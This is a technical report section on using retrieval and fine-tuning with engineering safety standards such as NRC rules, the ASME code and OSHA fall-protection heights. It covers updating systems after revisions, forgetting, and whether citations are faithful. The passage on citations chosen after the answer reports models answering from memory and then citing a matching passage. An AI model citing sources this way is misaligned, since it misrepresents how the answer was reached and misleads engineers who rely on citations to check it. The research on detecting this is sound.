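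It is also hard to predict whether a particular system will rely more on its memory or the prompt. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), the effect of training after the initial stage on this balance varies between model families, and the wording of the question can also shift it substantially. *Task Matters* (2025) finds that conflicts between memory and prompt do little harm when a model only has to copy text, but much more when the task requires background knowledge. A system might therefore quote an amended clause correctly and still judge a design by the old limit.

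#### Better training examples

Poor training answers can also teach a model to ignore its sources. In *Listen to the Context*, Thulke, Kemmler and colleagues (2025) studied ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for climate science. Retrieved passages supported 30% of the claims in its answers, compared with 48% for Llama 2 Chat, a general model built on the same base model.

The researchers traced much of the problem to the 3,328 training examples that included source passages, about 4% of the data. In the largest group of these examples, the passages supported only 43% of the claims in the target answers. Retraining without the 3,328 examples raised the share of the model's claims that were supported from 30% to 57%. Llama 3.1 Instruct, a newer general model without special climate training, reached 67%. GPT-4o did the scoring, and Thulke and colleagues say that people still need to check the results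 more thoroughly.

A more direct remedy is to train the model on passages with altered facts. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) provides 99,094 such examples. Software replaced the name that answers each question with another of the same type, so the model can answer correctly only by using the passage. For a standard, developers could change 900 °F to 870 °F in a copy of the paragraph and train the model to answer 870 °F.

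Fine-tuning a model to read retrieved clauses makes it depend more on the search. If the search returns a superseded clause, a model that always follows the retrieved text will apply the old limit, even if it has learned the current one.

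## What happens when the standard is revised?

Updating a retrieval system for a revised standard means adding the new text, while updating a fine-tuned model requires more training. With either method, the old rules usually have to stay available because plants and buildings designed to them remain in use for decades.

### How often the text changes

ISO committees review each standard at least every five years and then confirm, revise or withdraw it. ASME publishes a new edition of the Boiler and Pressure Vessel Code every two years, most recently in 2025. The National Electrical Code, the model for US wiring rules, comes out every three years, and its latest edition is dated 2026.

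Standards bodies also make smaller changes between editions. ISO issues amendments and corrections. ASME issues errata and Code Cases, which permit alternatives to the published rules. The National Fire Protection Association, which publishes the electrical code, issues errata and "tentative interim amendments". An erratum can correct a limit without changing the year on the cover, so a system that records only the year can't distinguish the misprinted limit from the corrected one.

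Regulations have no editions, and the NRC can amend a single paragraph on any date. It is now rewriting much of its rulebook. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, gave the agency until 23 November 2026 to finish. In March 2026 the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed 28 rules. Twelve of them affect Part 50, which contains § 50.55a and its heater-sheath paragraph.

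The NRC's overhaul of its rules is running well past the deadline. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), compiled on 1 September from the NRC's own dates, puts the final versions of 14 rules between 12 January and 31 March 2027. One is the 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing described in Patel's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (2026). Another, according to gHale's *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (2026), would apply to existing plants as well as new applicants. Murphy's *US nuclear regulator’s overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* (2026) quotes the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, as expecting the overhaul to continue "well into next year".

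Some rules did become final in the autumn. One lets applicants for commercial reactors use evidence from government demonstration reactors, and *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (gHale, 2026) calls it the first major change to the reactor regulations under the order. The March list showed only Part 50 as affected, but the NRC's final text also amends Part 53, a new set of reactor rules published on 30 March. An update planned from the list would have missed the Part 53 changes. The most recent step, on 12 November, was a rule that narrows the reviews done by the agency's reactor safety committee, as reported in *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026).

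Which text applies depends on more than its publication date. The new rule on contested licensing hearings takes effect 30 days after publication and covers only hearing opportunities that open on or after that date, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). A system that switched to the new text on publication day would be wrong about every case for a month, and about older cases for longer. A provision can also lapse without being replaced. The NRC says its Sunset Rule, final since January, attached conditional expiry dates to existing provisions.

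### Why the newest edition is often the wrong one

A plant normally keeps its code of record when the publisher issues a new edition. Regulators also adopt editions late. The NRC planned to approve the 2023 Edition of the ASME code on 20 January 2027, when the 2025 Edition will be about 18 months old. In December 2026, "the latest edition of Section III" could therefore mean the 2025 Edition, the latest from ASME, or the 2021 Edition, the latest in the regulation. The gap is longer for IEEE 603. The NRC scheduled its rule adopting the 2018 version for 30 October 2026, and until then the regulation named the 1991 version.

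US states adopt the electrical code at different times, and some add their own amendments, so identical factories on either side of a state line can fall under different editions. Two versions can also be valid at once, as EN 50128 and EN 50716 were for railway software.

Even a single plant can follow several editions of a standard at once. American nuclear operators periodically move their inspection programmes to newer editions of the ASME code, while the reactor vessel remains under the edition it was built to. The right edition depends on whether the question is about inspection or original design.

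A language model shouldn't be left to guess which edition of a standard governs a project. In the Idaho study, GPT-4o guessed the Farley plant's code of record and was wrong by several years. A safer design uses a register, maintained by people, that lists each project's location, relevant dates and governing editions. The software looks up the project in the register before it searches, and if the question doesn't name a project, it prompts the user for one.

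### Updating the documents

Suppose the NRC lowers the heater-sheath limit from 900 °F to 850 °F on 1 March 2027, for designs that begin on or after that date. The system then needs two records for one paragraph:

| Field | Old record | New record |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraph | § 50.55a(b)(1)(vi) | § 50.55a(b)(1)(vi) |
| Limit | 900 °F | 850 °F |
| Designs begun | before 1 March 2027 | from 1 March 2027 |
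| ASME versions covered | 1995 Addenda to 2013 Edition | 1995 Addenda to 2013 Edition |

The regulation has dates and the ASME code has editions, so a single "edition" label would not cover both. An update takes five steps.

1. The owner adds the amended paragraph as a new chunk. The drone assistant of Immordino and colleagues makes this fairly simple, because they cut the rules by hand into one chunk per article. They can add sources and rebuild the index without changing the search or the model. Revised tables need more work, since a language model has to describe each one in prose and a person has to link it to the surrounding sections.
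2. The owner gives the old chunk an end date and keeps it.
3. Software rebuilds every chunk that contains a copy of the old text. RegulaRAG, for example, attaches referenced paragraphs to the chunks that mention them, so an amended limit could survive in dozens of places.
4. When a question arrives, the software removes chunks that don't apply to the project, then searches the rest. If it searched first, ten near-identical versions of a clause could fill all ten places in the results, and a later filter might leave none.
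5. The owner reruns the test questions for both old and new projects.

Dates work better as a filter than as part of a similarity score. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, rank facts about current events with this formula:

score = *a* × similarity + (1 − *a*) × exp(−Δ / τ)

Here Δ is the gap between the date of the fact and the period in the question, τ controls how quickly old facts lose weight, and *a* balances meaning against time. If τ is one year, a clause that lapsed 30 days before the period in the question still receives 92% of the full time score. That is reasonable for news, where a slightly older article may still help, but a lapsed clause doesn't apply at all, even if its wording matches the question perfectly.

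### Updating the weights

Developers who fine-tuned a model on the 900 °F limit have more to do.

1. They find every training example that came from the old paragraph. With the rewriting method of Tang and colleagues, there could be 3,200 for a single passage.
2. They delete those examples or, if older projects still need the limit, add the dates and editions to which it applies. They then write examples for the new limit.
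3. They retrain. Starting again from the original model repeats all the earlier work, while continuing from the current model is quicker but may damage what it has learned.
4. They ask about the limit in many different wordings, with and without a date. A model that answers 850 °F once may still answer 900 °F when someone calls the sheath a "jacket".
5. They rerun the tests on the rest of the standard, including clauses that nobody revised.

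Developers cannot put an end date on a superseded requirement in a model's weights, because the weights hold no separate record of it. Further training can make the old answer less probable, but only testing can show whether the model still gives it.

### What happens to older knowledge

Liu and colleagues tested both methods on facts that change, such as who runs a company or who is the world's richest person. They collected dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025 and asked about those facts and earlier events. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small model whose original training ended in December 2023.

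| Method | Events before 2024 | One new fact | One subject on several dates | Several subjects and dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 46.0 | 11.3 | 1.4 | 1.7 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | 35.1 | 71.2 | 4.1 | 10.2 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.8 | 80.3 | 39.9 | 17.0 |
| Repeated search | 6.3 | 64.5 | 47.3 | 32.2 |
| Chronos (time-aware retrieval) | 50.5 | 92.4 | 63.8 | 61.0 |

Fine-tuning taught the model many new facts but lowered its score on old ones by 11 points. It barely helped with questions that span several dates, so it would probably be of little use to an engineer who wants to know how a limit changed between editions.

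Plain retrieval did far more damage to old knowledge because the searchable collection held only facts from 2024 onwards. When asked about 2014, the software still supplied recent facts, and the model used them. A standards system can easily avoid this by keeping superseded editions in its index. A company that deleted them would create the same problem for anyone working on an old plant.

Chronos, the researchers' own method, avoids this problem by asking the model to recall earlier events and adding them to a timeline with the retrieved facts. Without the recall step, the GPT-4o version's accuracy on old events fell from 64.0% to 6.3%, so the correct answers about those events came mostly from the model's memory. For safety standards, the collection should include the old editions themselves.

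#### Losses from one update to the next

Standards are revised many times, so testing a single update is not enough. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) used 12 methods to update five small models with 283 new findings about cancer treatments, delivered in 48 weekly batches. Each finding compares two treatments for a particular condition.

Continued training raised accuracy on the latest findings by up to 50 percentage points, but the models lost 20 to 30 points of that gain on findings from earlier batches. SEEKR, the method that lost the least, mixes earlier examples into each new round of training. Its accuracy on past updates stayed about 30 points above the original model's.

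Models could recall a finding without being able to use it. Averaged over the continued-training methods, accuracy rose by 49 points on the original question, by 36 when the researchers reworded it and by 19 when they reversed the order of the treatments. Accuracy barely rose on questions that required reasoning from the finding or recommending a treatment. A model with the same weakness could reproduce the new 850 °F limit and still approve a heater sheath at 870 °F.

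Retrieval's results were steady from batch to batch but poor. BM25 search added only 11 points on the original question, compared with 69 for plain retrieval on single new facts in Liu and colleagues' test. The search tasks were very different. Liu and colleagues stored short dated facts that closely matched their questions, while Thede and colleagues used abstracts of clinical studies, and the right one was among the first three results only about 40% of the time. The models also made poor use of what the search found. When the researchers put the correct evidence in the prompt, scores rose by 20 to 50 points on every kind of question. A revision is easy to add to a retrieval system, but the search must still find the revised text when it is needed.

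Xu and colleagues tested a longer sequence, training models on up to 100,000 news documents in successive stages. Accuracy fell from about 27% to 12% with ordinary full fine-tuning but stayed above 30% with their system, RING, which stores documents in a separate part of the network. Mixing original data into the training raised accuracy to about 18% for full fine-tuning and more than 33% for RING.

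Keeping the original weights separate from the new material therefore seems to prevent much of the loss. But the test scores a model on retaining old documents, and when a standard is revised the model must also stop applying some of them. Xu and colleagues recommend RING for fairly stable collections, because adding or deleting a document requires retraining.

#### A study that found no catastrophic forgetting

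In *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) found no "catastrophic forgetting", or severe loss of earlier knowledge, when they continued training six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used web pages collected after each model's original training had ended. Five of the six models then did better on questions about both earlier and later news. Average scores on 13 general tests stayed within 0.01 of their starting values.

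The training data explains much of the disagreement with the other studies. Only 30% to 40% of the web addresses in each collection were new. The rest had appeared in earlier collections, and many of those pages were probably unchanged, so the models were trained on old material again while they learned the new. MedKIT's weekly findings had little such overlap.

Most clauses in a new edition of a standard are usually unchanged. Fine-tuning on the whole document would repeat the model's earlier training on those clauses, but fine-tuning only on the amendments would not. Neither would repeat its training on the old version of a changed clause, which an existing plant may still need.

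The averages also hide a good deal of forgetting. On true/false questions about earlier events, between 8.5% and 13.1% of all answers changed from right to wrong, depending on the model. For Llama 3.1 8B, 8.2% changed from wrong to right and 8.5% from right to wrong, so the total barely moved. Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses to begin with. But across all the training settings, models that learned more also forgot more, losing about 0.6 more answers for each additional one gained.

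For general knowledge, learning new facts can be worth forgetting some old ones. In a safety standard, a newly learned clause does not make up for a forgotten one, so a developer has to compare answers clause by clause before and after each update rather than rely on an unchanged average score.

### Damage to clauses that nobody revised

When a model is fine-tuned on a revised standard, the unchanged clauses it is most likely to start getting wrong may be those that many others depend on. In *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to teach models false replacements for known facts, such as Lyon as the capital of France. They then checked other facts up to five links away in a graph built from Wikipedia. About 36% of previously correct answers became wrong. Facts whose answers appear in many other facts were the most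 likely to change.

Defined terms play a similar role in a standard. If dozens of clauses use the term "Class 1 component", training the model on a change to one clause might alter how it interprets the term in the others. The experiment used false statements about general knowledge and trained intensively on each one, so the figure for real amendments could be much lower.

Similar names increased the risk, as in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments. When the names of the updated item and its neighbour had a similarity of at least 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, 63.5% of the correct answers about the neighbour became wrong. Fewer than 1% of the pairs were that similar, but clause numbers often are. For example, NB-3200 and NB-3600 have a similarity of 0.86.

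The researchers reduced the damage by training the model to keep its original answers on a small set of highly connected facts. Developers could do the same with a standard's definitions, scope clauses and frequently cited clauses.

### One adapter for each edition

With LoRA, developers can stop one edition from overwriting another by training a separate set of the added matrices, called an adapter, for each edition. The software then loads the adapter for the project's code of record. Training an adapter for the 2021 Edition can't change the one for 2013, because the two adapters share no trained weights.

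Storing a separate adapter for each of the 89 editions and addenda of Section III would take little space. The adapter in the earlier example, with 16.8 million entries, would take about 34 megabytes at two bytes per entry, so 89 of them would take about 3 gigabytes. Öncel and colleagues needed larger adapters to match full training and recommend a rank of at least 128, which would raise the total to about 24 gigabytes. Preparing and testing 89 sets of training data would be a much bigger job than storing the adapters.

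Automatic selection can pick the wrong adapter, just as retrieval can pick the wrong chunk. Xu and colleagues tested LAG, which trains an adapter for each document and selects among them as it generates text. It answered 24.5% of the English questions correctly, compared with 26.9% for ordinary full fine-tuning, and the researchers blame wrong selections in a library of 170,000 documents. A company with a few dozen editions could use its project register to select the adapter instead.

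An adapter also doesn't erase the parts of several editions that the original model may already have learned from public text. Many questions involve more than one document, and an adapter for the ASME edition alone would miss the NRC's condition on heater sheaths.

Adapters kept separate from the original weights do make it easier to undo an update. American Nuclear Society's *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026) explains that the NRC sometimes issues a direct final rule, a shorter procedure for changes it considers noncontroversial. The NRC issued the Sunset Rule this way and then withdrew part of it. After a partial withdrawal, the owner of a retrieval system can restore the affected chunks and leave the others alone. Developers using a separate adapter can return to its previous version in moments, but they also lose everything else the adapter learned in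 the same round of training, including the parts of the rule that remain in force.

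## Can an engineer trace the answer back to the clause?

A citation lets an engineer check an answer against the standard, but citations can be wrong in several ways. Suppose a system tells the heater-sheath designer that the limit is 900 °F and cites paragraph (b)(1)(vi). Four questions decide how much that citation is worth:

1. Does the paragraph exist?
2. If the answer quotes the paragraph, is the wording exact?
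3. Does the paragraph support the sentence that cites it?
4. Did the model use the paragraph to write the sentence, or did it settle on the answer first and find a citation afterwards?

An engineer with the regulation open can answer every question except the last, which depends on what happened inside the model. Even a citation that passes all four checks may not apply to the case. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a legal source must also fit the jurisdiction and the date.

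### Checking that the clause exists

A closed-book model generates a citation the same way it generates other text, by predicting likely tokens one at a time. After "§ 50.55a(b)(1)", the most likely next tokens look like a paragraph number, even if the regulation has no such paragraph.

Lawyers have run into this problem often. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that a public tracker of AI hallucinations in court had reached 2,203 cases, more than half of them (1,264) from 2026. The paper also cites a test of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of hallucinated citations did not fall consistently. GPT-5.1 did worse than the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024.

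A retrieval system can catch invented clauses because it has a list of the real ones. Software extracts each citation from the answer, puts it into a standard format and looks it up in the index, as GEMS-RAG does. It can then reject any citation that has no match.

The measured rate of invented citations depends heavily on how complete the index used to check them is. Ovcharov (2026), in *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle*, had four commercial models answer 100 questions about Ukrainian law without retrieval. Software looked up every cited article in an index of the articles that Ukrainian courts had cited. With a small early index, 15% to 21% of the citations seemed to be invented. With a much larger index built ten weeks later, the rate for the same answers fell to between 0.1% and 1.1%.

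The small index had also rejected 54 citations from a separate retrieval system, but Ovcharov checked them and found that all 54 articles were real. The large index rejected only four articles. Two had numbers beyond the end of their codes, one was real, and one may have been repealed. The owner of a standards system can avoid most such gaps by building the index from the standards themselves. But if the owner has deleted old editions, the check will reject correct citations to a plant's code of record.

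The existence of a cited provision is weak evidence that the citation is correct, because legal codes and standards usually number their provisions in sequence. Ukraine's Civil Code runs to article 1308, so a model that guessed a lower number would nearly always name a real article. A citation to footnote 11 in the 2007 Edition of Section III would also pass the check, although it is the wrong footnote.

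Software can check a quotation by comparing it with the stored text, character by character. This would catch a "should" in place of "shall", but not a number that the parser had already lost or misread, or a paraphrase that leaves out an exception.

### Measuring support

Researchers measure support with two scores. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the claims they accompany. Citation recall is the share of claims fully supported by their citations. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) also counts partial support when a claim's citations fully support it together but none does alone.

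Suppose the designer receives an answer with five claims and six citations:

| Claim | Source cited | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Designers may use Subsection NH only for Type 316 pressurizer heater sheaths | Paragraph (b)(1)(vi) | Yes |
| The service temperature may not exceed 900 °F | Paragraph (b)(1)(vi) | Yes |
| | Subsection NH | No |
| Subsection NH covers elevated-temperature service, but the NRC restricts its use | Subsection NH | In part |
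| | Paragraph (b)(1)(vi) | In part |
| The condition also covers the 2015 Edition | Paragraph (b)(1)(vi) | No |
| The designer may not use Subsection NH at 950 °F | None | |

Four of the six citations count as supporting, so precision is 67%. Three of the five claims have full support, so recall is 60%. The claim with no citation is the one the designer asked about, but neither score gives it extra weight. Each score is easy to inflate on its own. A system that cited the entire regulation and ASME code for every claim would have high recall but very low precision.

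### A test on nuclear standards

A simpler method compares the cited clause number with the one in an answer key. Hwang and Lee (2026) used it in *Nuclear Compliance* to test four commercial models on the safety standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote 220 questions with reference answers, each based on a single sub-clause. A model earned 1 point for citing the right sub-clause, half a point for citing only the right requirement, and nothing otherwise.

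Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average, 0.62, followed by Gemini 3.0 Flash and Gemini 3.0 Pro. GPT-5.2 had the lowest, 0.46. An average of 0.62 could mean, for example, that half the citations were exactly right, 24% got only the requirement right and 26% were wrong.

Hwang and Lee also measured how close each answer was in meaning to the reference answer. Gemini 3.0 Pro came first and Claude Sonnet 4.5 third, so the model with the closest answers did not have the best citations. Gemini 3.0 Pro may have had an advantage, since it wrote the reference answers.

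The study compares whole systems more than language models alone, because each developer's models used a different embedding model for the search. OpenAI's embedding model scored much lower than the other two on a general retrieval benchmark, which may explain part of GPT-5.2's low score. A similar gap can't explain Claude's lead over Gemini, because their embedding models scored nearly the same.

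The chunking may have lowered every score. The systems cut the text by length, so a chunk could contain the words of a sub-clause without its number, and a model can't reliably cite a number that isn't in its prompt. Storing the clause number with every chunk would remove this source of error.

### Real sources that don't support the answer

The best-known evidence on unsupported citations comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial research tools that use retrieval, and graded the answers by hand. They called a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cited a source that did not support it, and "ungrounded" if it left its key claims uncited. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was incorrect or misgrounded.

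| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, but Magesh and colleagues point out that this is true only in the sense that the links lead to real documents. When asked for notable opinions written by a judge who never existed, Lexis+ AI cited a real case that another judge had decided. In another answer, it presented a rule as good law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool several times stated the opposite of what the cited court had decided. Checking these citations against an index would not have revealed the errors, and a reader would have to study the decisions to find them.

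The percentages include answers that were simply wrong as well as those with bad citations, so they are not rates of bad citations. They are often misquoted. Ovcharov, for example, describes them as rates of fabricated citations.

The tools have changed since 2024, but there are few newer measurements. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) finds that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly, and that each covers particular tools and tasks at one point in time. In October 2026, *Commit or Abstain?* still relied on the 2024 figures for commercial tools. It also describes how a court that month reviewed filings containing statements that the author had taken from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

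### Citations chosen after the answer

Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool wrote its statements first and added citations in a second pass. A model can do something similar within a single answer, by answering from memory and then citing a passage that seems to match. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

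They tested for it by copying a few words from one of Command R+'s answers into a retrieved passage that the model had not cited, then asking the question again. When the same statement reappeared, the model cited the altered passage 57% of the time. With random passages, the figure was 12%.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on a smaller model and added a control without the copied words. In one case, the model had correctly named the actor who played the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about him. The researchers added four words of that answer to the plot summary of an unrelated Batman episode, and the model cited the summary instead. The copied words caused the model to switch its citation in 9% to 15% of cases on three sets of Wikipedia questions, and in 3% on web text. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge that the model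 may just have been following its instruction to cite the passages, since the altered passage did contain the words.

Research on a model's internal workings is consistent with this. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one, then swapped parts of its internal state between the two runs. The decision to cite depended heavily on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. The evidence comes from one small model and simple factual questions. If larger models work similarly, standards are a difficult case, because many clauses and editions repeat the same component names.

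When an engineer checks a single answer and the cited clause supports it, it matters little whether the model used that clause. But a model that answers 900 °F from memory and then cites the right paragraph will look reliable until the NRC changes the limit. Wallat and colleagues suggest changing the relevant fact in the passage to see whether the model's answer changes too.

Some developers add citations after the answer is written. Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared this with citing during writing, mostly using Llama 3.1 8B. On a fact-checking test, citing during writing scored 94% for correctness but supplied only 27% of the expected citations. Citing afterwards scored 75% for correctness and supplied 74% of the citations. Saxena and colleagues recommend citing afterwards for high-stakes work because it covers more of the sources.

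That advice is risky for compliance questions. A search that starts from a finished answer looks for text that agrees with it. If the draft wrongly tells the designer to go ahead at 950 °F, the search will easily find Subsection NH but may never retrieve the NRC's condition.

### Idaho's evidence chain

Mandelli, Wang and O'Rear, another team at Idaho National Laboratory, built a drafting system that treats the chain of evidence, not the model, as authoritative. The model may only put retrieved evidence into words, without adding facts of its own. In *From Data to Evidence*, they used the system to draft a safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University.

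Every chunk carries a record of its document, page, section and time of entry, along with a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text. The record stays with the chunk through to the finished draft, so a reviewer can trace a sentence to a particular paragraph or table. Before any writing starts, software checks whether the search has found evidence for each required topic. Four safeguards then apply to the draft:

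1. The prompt tells the model to cite a specific chunk for every factual claim.
2. The model inserts a marker wherever the evidence doesn't cover a required topic.
3. Software compares each sentence with the retrieved chunks and flags it for a person if the highest cosine similarity is below 0.30.
4. A second model can review the flagged sentences and record its judgement.

The system worked on 53 sections in about 90 minutes. The first draft contained 201 markers for missing information, in 28 of the 47 sections the model wrote. In an ordinary draft, fluent prose might have hidden those gaps. Another check found three values that differed between chapters, including the reactor's rated power.

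The first draft also had four critical factual errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although the reactor uses low-enriched uranium. The search had returned general NRC guidance written for other types of reactor. Being able to trace the answer to a genuine document therefore did not prevent the error, though it would help a reviewer find the cause.

The similarity check is also a weak test of support. It can flag a sentence about a subject the evidence never mentions, but a sentence giving a limit of 950 °F would be almost as similar to the heater-sheath paragraph as one giving 900 °F. Mandelli and colleagues describe the threshold as a rule of thumb set on this one collection.

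They corrected the search instructions, redrafted nine sections and reported that no unsupported claims remained. Since they made the corrections after seeing the errors, this result is weak evidence of how many errors a first draft for another reactor would contain.

### Can a fine-tuned model learn to cite?

Researchers have also tried to train models to cite from memory. *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024) argues that such citations may be more faithful than those from retrieval, because the model itself links the fact to its source. Huang, Chen and colleagues tested the idea on realistic documents in *Cite Pretrain* (2025).

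A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, trained on documents with their titles added to the text, reached a citation precision of only 2.4% on questions about scientific papers. Further training on generated questions and answers that linked titles to facts and facts to titles raised precision to 32.6%, but it took 2.75 billion tokens of generated text, seven times the length of the original documents. On documents written after the model's original training, precision rose from 2.4% to 24.4%.

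The software let the model cite only titles from a known list, so every cited document existed, but most citations still named the wrong document. Some of the documents marked wrong may also have supported the answer, since the scoring accepted only one source per question. Without special training or a restricted list, GPT-4.1 scored 93 out of 100 for the accuracy of its answers about scientific papers and zero for its citations.

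Clauses would probably be harder for a model to cite than papers. Huang and colleagues found that models memorised descriptive titles better than numerical identifiers, and clause numbers such as "NB-3683.4(c)(1)" are not descriptive. Their models also only had to name a document, while an engineer needs the clause and the edition. Citing from memory did better than retrieval only when the search was poor, and combining the two generally did best.

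Fine-tuning a model to cite retrieved passages is more practical, but the benefit seems to be small. Saxena and colleagues found that retrieval improved citations far more than fine-tuning did, raising correctness on the fact-checking test from 27% to 77%. The training also has to reward good citations. Khan and Bhuyan tested three models that other researchers had trained with rewards based mainly on correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than their shared base model, and one did slightly worse. Khan and Bhuyan propose using their test in training and penalizing the model whenever copied words lead it to cite the wrong passage.

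## How does a genuine clause lead to a confident wrong answer?

An engineer can check a cited clause, find it quoted accurately and still get the wrong answer, because the clause may cover a different kind of work or depend on a condition in another part of the standard. For example, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires employers to provide guardrails, safety nets or harnesses when people work above a height that depends on the job.

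### Four heights for one hazard

Fall protection is required at 4 feet in general industry, which includes factories (Code of Federal Regulations, 2023, § 1910.28(b)(1)(i)), and at 6 feet in construction (§ 1926.501(b)(1), in OSHA's *Duty to have fall protection*). Scaffolds and steel erection have separate rules. The Hive Makes' *OSHA Fall Protection in Construction* gives 10 feet for scaffolds, and Ulonia gives 15 feet for steel erection. Both are unofficial guides, so an engineer should check those figures against the regulations.

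Suppose a factory worker stands at an unguarded edge 5 feet above the floor, and the safety engineer asks whether the worker needs fall protection.

| Rule the system cites | Height | Answer for the 5-foot edge |
|---|---|---|
| General industry, § 1910.28 | 4 feet | Yes |
| Construction, § 1926.501 | 6 feet | No |
| Scaffolds, Part 1926, Subpart L | 10 feet | No |
| Steel erection, Part 1926, Subpart R | 15 feet | No |

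All four rules are real, but only the general-industry rule governs this job. The other three would leave the worker unprotected.

On a construction scaffold 12 feet up, the 10-foot rule applies. Applying the 4-foot or 6-foot rule would also give the right answer, though for the wrong reason, while applying the 15-foot rule would give the wrong answer. A test that graded only the yes-or-no answer would therefore miss two of the three misapplied clauses.

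Search software could easily confuse the general-industry and construction clauses. Both concern an employee on a walking-working surface with an unprotected side or edge, and neither contains the name of its industry. The 4-foot clause is in § 1910.28, but eCFR's *Walking-Working Surfaces* shows that the sentence limiting it to general industry is in § 1910.21, so a chunk of § 1910.28 would not include that sentence.

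### Six kinds of misapplied clause

1. Wrong scope. The clause covers other work or equipment, as when a system applies the construction height in a factory.

2. Wrong edition. The clause was correct for another date or project. South Korea split its fire safety code into two new codes in 2022, and Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, report that models trained on earlier text often give obsolete requirements. Filtering by the project's governing edition before the search helps prevent this.

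3. Missing exception. The general rule applies except in a case like this one. According to ISHN's *Regulation 29 CFR 1926.501*, a trade publication's summary, OSHA requires fall protection above dangerous machinery at any height. A system that knew only the 4-foot rule would leave a worker 3 feet above such a machine unprotected. Missing exceptions were also among the main faults in the GEMS-RAG answers.

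4. Missing definition. A word in the clause has a narrower meaning than usual. J. J. Keller, a compliance publisher, gives the construction definition of a walking/working surface, which excludes ladders, vehicles and trailers. Without it, a model might apply the 6-foot clause to someone standing on a trailer.

5. Advice read as a requirement. The model turns "should" into "must", or drops a qualifier. In a test by Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, the source material gave 6.5 as the English score that most university programmes require, and a model presented it as the score needed.

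6. Wrong table row or unit. The model takes the limit from a neighbouring row, or confuses similar units. A pressure of 54 psig is measured from atmospheric pressure and one of 54 psia from a vacuum, so they differ by about 14.7 pounds per square inch.

Better search can supply a missing scope clause, exception or definition, but it can't stop a model from presenting a recommendation as a requirement or misreading a table when the text is already in the prompt.

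### Why better search leaves these errors in place

Suppose the search finds the right clause for 90% of questions, and the model applies it correctly 90% of the time. Out of 100 questions, the system answers 81 correctly with the right clause. In another 9 it cites the right clause and gives the wrong answer:

0.90 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.09, or 9%

The search misses the right clause for the remaining 10. If the system gets each of those 10 wrong while citing another genuine clause, the total rises to 19 wrong answers with a genuine citation.

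| Right clause found | Applied correctly | Wrong answer citing the right clause | Right clause missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 9% | 10% |
| 99% | 90% | 9.9% | 1% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% | 10% |

Improving the search to 99% makes the system much better overall, but it slightly increases the number of wrong answers that cite the right clause. Only applying the clause more accurately reduces them. Even a 9% rate matters in an assessment with many questions. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one such error in 20 answers is 1 − 0.91²⁰, or about 85%.

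### Idaho's four retrieval failures

In the Idaho nuclear study, Mapes and colleagues looked for ways that retrieval could fail. They took one sentence from the Farley plant's application. The sentence describes how a water spray keeps the pressure in the reactor containment below its design limit of 54 psig after a loss of coolant or a break in a main steam line. They turned this sentence into questions and searched about 7,000 pages of plant documents for the answers.

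| Failure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong document | What is the peak design pressure of the containment? | The search returned an irrelevant document, and the model answered "I don't know" |
| Source not verified | The same question, typed as keywords | The model correctly gave 54 psig, but cited a table that doesn't contain the figure |
| Memory used instead of documents | Does the spray keep the pressure below the design limit? | The search returned irrelevant text, and the model answered yes from memory |
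| Invented detail | Does the spray increase or decrease the peak pressure? | The model correctly answered "decrease", but expanded MSLB (main steam-line break) as "Minor Stationary Leak" |

The search that returned the wrong document did the least harm, because the model abstained. The prompt told it to answer "I don't know" when unsure, but this did not stop it from answering the question about the spray from memory.

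In the other three cases the main answer was correct, so a grader who checked only the conclusion would have found no fault. The researchers chose a sentence they expected to cause problems, so these examples don't show how often each failure occurs.

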